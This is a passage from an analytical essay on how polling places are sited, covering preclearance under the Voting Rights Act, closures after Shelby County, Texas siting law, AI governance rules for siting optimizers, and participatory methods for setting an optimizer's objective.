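Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get approval from the Department of Justice or a federal court in Washington before changing any voting rule or practice. This process was called preclearance. Congress first applied it to places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and had low voter registration in 1964, and later added others, including Texas and Arizona (Komisarchik and White 2025, *Throwing Away the Umbrella*).

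Officials had to prove that the change "neither has the purpose nor will have the effect" of restricting the vote because of race, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*. Motives mattered, but a harmful effect alone was enough to block a change, so a reviewer could reject a closure without knowing why officials wanted it or what their software had minimised.

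Courts judged the effect by comparing the new arrangement with the old one. Suppose group Y in the three-town example is a racial minority and the polling place is at km 4. Moving it to km 0 would double group Y's average journey from 4 km to 8 km, so the county would struggle to get approval. But if the polling place had always been at km 0, the county could have left it there without approval. Because preclearance used existing service as the baseline, officials had to defend the result of a change but never had to state an objective. Reviewers also needed a measure of "worse off", and in Florida the choice of measure changes which group counts as worse off.

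The department reviewed 556,268 changes between 1965 and 2013. Between 1982 and 2005 it objected to about 2,300 of 400,000 changes, or 0.6%, and asked for more information about almost 14,000. The low rate could mean that the process had become a formality, but Komisarchik and White point out that officials may also have avoided proposing changes they expected the department to reject.

Preclearance also gave outsiders advance notice of voting changes. Clarke (2019) testified to Congress that discrimination can take the form of small local changes, such as merging polling places, in towns that outsiders don't monitor.

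In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, because Congress had not updated it for decades. Congress could write a new one but has not.

### Closures and turnout after 2013

ABC News found that the number of Election Day polling places fell from about 116,000 in 2012 to fewer than 89,000 in 2022, and that closures accelerated after the ruling. This national figure includes many places that had never needed federal approval. Barton County, Kansas, for example, cut its polling places from 40 to 11 over three decades, and some residents had to drive 18 miles to vote. The county clerk gave cost as the main reason, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Polling Places Remain a Target Ahead of November Elections* (2018).

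Comparing formerly supervised areas with the rest of the country is more informative. Vice's *How the Gutting of the Voting Rights Act Led to Closed Polls* reported that the formerly supervised areas had 10% more people per polling place. In the 18 counties it examined closely, many of the closed polling places were in neighbourhoods with large minority populations, though those counties may not be typical.

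*Democracy Diverted*, a report by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, counted 52 fewer polling places in Harris County, Texas, and 37 fewer in each of two other Texas counties. Many Texas closures came when counties began letting people vote at any site, which also helps explain them. Researchers can still measure journeys to polling places from public records, so the Leadership Conference, which campaigns for voting rights, goes too far in saying that nobody can assess the effect on minority communities without Section 5. But counties no longer have to supply the evidence themselves.

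North Carolina provides a better comparison because only about half of its counties needed federal approval. *The Politics of Locating Polling Places*, by Shepherd, Fresh and colleagues, tracked precinct and polling-place changes there across the 2008, 2012 and 2016 presidential elections and found little evidence that ending preclearance affected where officials put polling places. Officials appointed by Republicans were no more likely to move Black voters' polling places than white voters'. In some counties, officials seemed to target the other party's voters, but in about as many they seemed to target their own party's, as would happen by chance. The study covers one state and one election after the ruling, and Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out manipulation in individual counties.

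Turnout studies seem to disagree. Komisarchik and White compared counties across the country and found no significant change in the gap between Black and white turnout. *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2022) used census blocks, which are much smaller than counties, in the formerly covered states and their neighbours. It found that Black turnout fell by about one percentage point relative to white turnout, with larger losses in counties with more Black and Hispanic residents.

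These results differ less than they appear to. Komisarchik and White's main estimate is a relative loss of 0.7 points for Black voters, with a 95% range from a loss of about 2.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A one-point loss is well within that range. The studies also measure turnout differently, one among eligible citizens and the other among registered voters.

Neither study isolates the effect of polling places. Formerly covered states also adopted photo identification laws soon after the ruling, and Komisarchik and White measured poll workers per voter rather than closures. They note that overall counts of polling places could hide closures in particular neighbourhoods. A study described by Votebeat (2024) found the largest effects in counties that had previously received a federal objection. If that is right, the loss of preclearance mattered most in a limited number of places, and a national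 average would understate its effect there.

### What remains of Section 2

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act applies nationwide and still lets voters sue over racial discrimination. But voters usually have to wait for officials to act, then collect evidence and pay lawyers, whereas preclearance required officials to make their case before acting.

Demos' *Voting Rights and Representation in the Aftermath of Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) distinguishes vote denial, which concerns barriers to casting a ballot, from vote dilution, which concerns weakening a group's voting strength, usually through district lines. Closing a polling place is a form of vote denial. In *Brnovich v. DNC* (2021), the Supreme Court announced what FindLaw describes as "guideposts" that make vote denial claims harder to win, including the size of the burden, the other ways to vote and the strength of the state's reasons.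 A county can therefore defend a closure by pointing to early voting or to the money it saves.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court tightened the rules for vote dilution claims in *Louisiana v. Callais* by requiring evidence that supports a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The case was about congressional districts, and it is uncertain how far the ruling reaches. Cox (2026), a critic of the ruling, told the Senate that this uncertainty would lead to a flurry of litigation. A judge could extend the ruling to polling places because the Court's reasoning rests on the constitutional ban on intentional discrimination.

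The ruling gives stated objectives new legal importance, because challengers must now produce an alternative map that meets all of the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones, without using race to draw it. If courts applied this test to the three towns, the wording of the county's goal could decide the case. If the goal is the shortest possible average journey, only km 0 meets it, so group Y has no alternative to offer. If the goal is an average of no more than 4 km, km 4 also qualifies and gives both groups the same average journey.

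Officials could exploit this by choosing a site first and then writing an objective that only that site meets, so stating an objective is a weak safeguard if nobody has to defend it. Justice Elena Kagan made a similar point about districts in her dissent, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), when she wrote that a "State need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander".

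The Court also said that if a state's own redistricting algorithm produced maps with districts where minority voters were the majority, and the state rejected those maps without a valid reason, this would support a strong inference of racial motive. By analogy, a county's saved solver runs could show that it passed over a plan that was just as good on its objective and better for minority voters, or that no such plan existed. A cautious lawyer might advise the county not to run alternatives, which would leave officials and voters knowing less.

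*Callais* also creates a problem for the group objective. Louisiana had deliberately created a second majority-Black district, and because its goal was racial, the Court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. A county that set its optimizer to shorten the journey of the worst-served racial group might face the same challenge. The analogy is imperfect because moving a polling place doesn't sort voters into different electorates. Defining groups by car ownership or neighbourhood would probably be safer. The county could still report journeys by race afterwards, since measuring a result by race is different from using race to choose it.

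*The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) describes state voting-rights acts as among the few protections left. Some impose requirements before a voting change takes effect. Virginia's 2021 act requires local governments either to publish plans to cut, merge or move polling places and invite comments, or to get the attorney general's approval. New York's 2022 act requires places with a record of discrimination to get approval for certain changes, including to the number and location of polling sites. Neither act requires officials to publish the objective an optimizer minimised. Texas has no comparable law, so no state or federal agency had to approve Tarrant County's closures based on their effect on minority voters.

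### Texas requires a method

Texas law comes close to requiring a stated objective. Under the Texas *Election Code*, as amended through 2021, a county that lets people vote at any site must adopt a "methodology" for choosing each location. It must also seek input from people or organisations that represent minority voters.

The code does not define a methodology or require the county to publish one. A list of criteria such as cost, parking and past turnout might qualify, even if nobody had decided how much weight to give each one. The requirement dates from a pilot programme that included the November 2008 election, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Countywide Polling Place Program Report to TX Legislature*. The Texas Legislature also considered a bill that would have put more sites in central business districts than in other areas of similar size. This rule would have been clearer,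 but it would have favoured people who work downtown over those who live far from it.

Texas law sets more precise constraints. In elections where people must vote in their own precinct, a county with more than 175,000 residents may not choose a polling site that makes any voter travel more than 25 miles. Under countywide voting, no district that elects a county commissioner may have more than twice as many sites as another. These rules limit the longest journey and the gap between areas, but only loosely, since a plan can legally give one district 20 sites and another 40.

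Rules about method also do little good if nobody knows who has to follow them. State of Elections (2019) reported that officials in South Carolina disagreed after 2013 about which body could choose polling places and precincts. Residents cannot easily demand reasons for closing a polling place when two offices both claim, or both deny, the power to close it.

### Do AI rules cover a siting tool?

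Suppose a local election office uses an optimizer to choose polling places. Four sets of rules on government use of AI might seem to apply, depending on the country.

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The Commission's 2025 guidance excludes some software that only speeds up or approximates established optimization methods, so an ordinary solver may fall outside the Act. A language model that writes the optimization program is an AI system, but that alone does not make its use high-risk.

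The Act's strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which probably doesn't include the siting tool. The entry on elections covers systems intended to influence the result or how people vote. An election office that chooses sites to shorten journeys does not intend to influence the result, even if its choice does so. The entry also excludes systems whose output people do not see directly, such as tools that help organise political campaigns administratively or logistically. That example concerns campaigns, not election offices, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers the siting tool.

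Similarly, the list covers software that assigns pupils to schools or sets priorities for dispatching fire engines, but not software that decides where to build a school or fire station.

If a siting tool were on the list, its supplier would have to document what the system is designed to optimise for. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a stated objective, but the supplier would have to give the document only to regulators who request it, not to the public. A public body would also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it might harm, and register a summary. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses on the list.

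Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines its technology more broadly, including rule-based systems and tools that only assist an official. However, it binds federal departments, not municipalities, and covers decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department choosing where to open an office could argue that the directive does not apply because nobody has a legal right to a nearby office. Where the directive does apply, the department must complete a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects, and publish the results, but it can describe the purpose without giving a formula.

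The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard fits best. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a "public effect", including decisions that aren't about individuals. Central government departments must publish a record explaining why they use each such tool and how it works. But the standard is voluntary for local councils, which choose polling places. A council that published a record could still describe the purpose as "improving access to voting" and leave out what the software minimised.

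Election law in Great Britain comes closer to making officials state and defend an objective. Councils must review their polling places every five years, invite comments and give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use software. A resident could use that process to ask which objective a council chose.

In the United States, federal guidance from April 2025 requires agencies to test and assess "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The guidance applies to federal agencies, so it does not cover the counties that run elections.

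| Rule | Does it bind a local election office's siting tool? | Must the office publish the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not as a high-risk system | No, though suppliers of high-risk systems must document it |
| Canadian directive | No, federal departments only | No, but departments publish an impact assessment |
| UK transparency standard | Voluntary for councils | Not explicitly |
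| US federal guidance | No, federal agencies only | No |

One reason for the gaps in these rules is that many protections begin with a decision about a particular person. European data-protection law, for example, gives people rights over certain decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. Someone who loses a benefit this way receives a decision and can challenge it. A siting plan lists buildings and names no residents, so the ten people at km 20 have no decision to appeal, even though they may travel 20 km. The phrase "public effect" in the UK standard shows that lawmakers can avoid this problem.

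The rules also depend on which technology officials use, although a board that picks sites with a spreadsheet can do as much harm as one that uses AI. Preclearance avoided this problem because it applied to any change in voting practice, however officials had decided on it. A siting law could work the same way. Whenever a county opened, closed or moved a site, it would have to publish its objective, its constraints, the buildings it considered and the best plan under at least one other objective. Residents could then see what the county had chosen and what it had rejected, although the plan might still be unfair.

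### Letting affected people set the weights

Disclosure still leaves the choice of objective to officials. WeBuildAI, a system that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, gave part of that choice to the people affected. Volunteers for a Pittsburgh nonprofit carried surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. The nonprofit's staff had to decide which organisation received each donation, and the nearest was not always the one in greatest need.

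The participants were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff. Each compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program used these answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and they chose the version that best matched their views.

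*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) summarises the next step. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option more points the higher it ranks. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt their models represented their beliefs and that the resulting distribution was fairer than before. The process also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions.

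The result of such a vote depends on who takes part. Suppose the residents of the three towns rank the sites from nearest to farthest, with two points for each first choice and one for each second choice.

| Who votes | km 0 | km 4 | km 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 residents | **150** | 130 | 20 |
| One representative from each town | 3 | **4** | 2 |

A vote of residents favours km 0 while a vote of towns favours km 4, so someone has to decide how much each group's vote counts before the participants can choose. Lee and colleagues also asked their participants that question, but the researchers still had to choose whom to ask.

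When votes are repeated, the same minority can also lose every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), which builds on WeBuildAI, looks for a ranking rule that is proportional over a series of decisions. Under such a rule, a tenth of the residents could get their way in about a tenth of siting decisions. This would help the residents of km 20 if a series of clinics, libraries and polling places were being sited, but not if the only decision were where to put one polling place for 20 years.

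Another project, published in 2020 by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, dealt with kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors. The researchers first asked members of the public which characteristics should matter, then had others choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They estimated a weight for each type of patient and used the weights only to choose between plans that allowed the same number of transplants. The public's views could therefore change who received a kidney but not reduce the number of people who did. A county could similarly let residents choose among plans whose average journeys are almost equal. However, most respondents were not patients, and some of their judgements, such as penalising drinkers, may be unfair. *Local Justice* also raises the worry that a system that learns people's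 preferences might perpetuate injustice.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes a deeper criticism, based on a study of school assignment in San Francisco. Systems that add up preferences rely on the assumptions that people already have fixed preferences among the options, that those preferences capture everything they care about, and that some way of adding them up shows what is best for the group. All three assumptions are doubtful for polling places. A resident of km 20 who ranks three buildings cannot ask for a second site, a bus or a postal ballot. Residents could make those requests at a meeting, although people with inflexible jobs might not be able to attend.

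*The Right to AI* (2025) reports that people are more willing to trust AI tools when they understand how and why the tools use certain data, but warns that consultations with no visible result can cause "participation fatigue." Officials should not treat silence as agreement, because refusing to take part can itself be a form of participation (*Power to the People?*, 2022).

### Who should choose?

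The case for elected officials is that voters can remove them and that they must already weigh polling places against roads, police and taxes. But they may be on the ballot at the polling places they choose, and a majority can protect its own supporters. Legislators face a similar conflict of interest over district lines, and the Congressional Research Service notes proposals in Congress to give that task to independent commissions. A state could do the same for polling places, which would reduce the conflict of interest but make it harder for voters to remove the people responsible.

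Experts can estimate waiting times and find plans that others would not think of. They can also tell when two objectives lead to almost the same result, which can avoid an unnecessary argument. But expertise in queues or geography does not settle how many extra kilometres 60 people should travel to spare ten people a long trip. The fire-company case in New York shows what can happen when a court treats such a judgement as a scientific finding.

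The people affected know about burdens that may be missing from the data, such as a road that floods or a bus that rarely comes. They have the strongest claim to be heard, but that does not mean a majority of them should decide alone.

It would be sensible for residents to help decide what counts as an unacceptable journey or wait, and for staff to work out what several objectives would do. The elected board would then choose one in public and answer for it. Having the board choose before anyone has seen the maps guards against self-interest, but the board may not understand what it is approving. One compromise is to show the board what each objective would have done in a past election, then have it commit to one for several future elections. Members could still guess who would gain, but they would not know exactly which buildings would be available.

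Some people object that making the objective explicit will turn a manageable disagreement into a fight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular outcome, and that societies depend on such agreements. Three commissioners might all vote for km 4, one because it treats the two groups equally, another because it is a compromise between the end towns, and the third because it has the best car park. If they had to vote on an objective first, they might never agree. The residents who lost would also learn that the board had formally ranked their interests below other people's.

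This objection is serious when officials choose sites by negotiation, but weaker when they use an optimizer, because the software needs a definite objective. If the board stays vague, an analyst or a language model has to supply one, and the commissioners' agreement depends on a choice that none of them made. In Boston, officials voted unanimously for vague goals on school start times, but conflict broke out as soon as parents saw the timetable.

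Officials can also publish the facts without agreeing on a philosophy. The three commissioners could approve km 4 for their separate reasons and still report the average and longest journeys for all three sites. The residents of km 20 might be angry, but they could ask each commissioner why a 16 km journey was acceptable.
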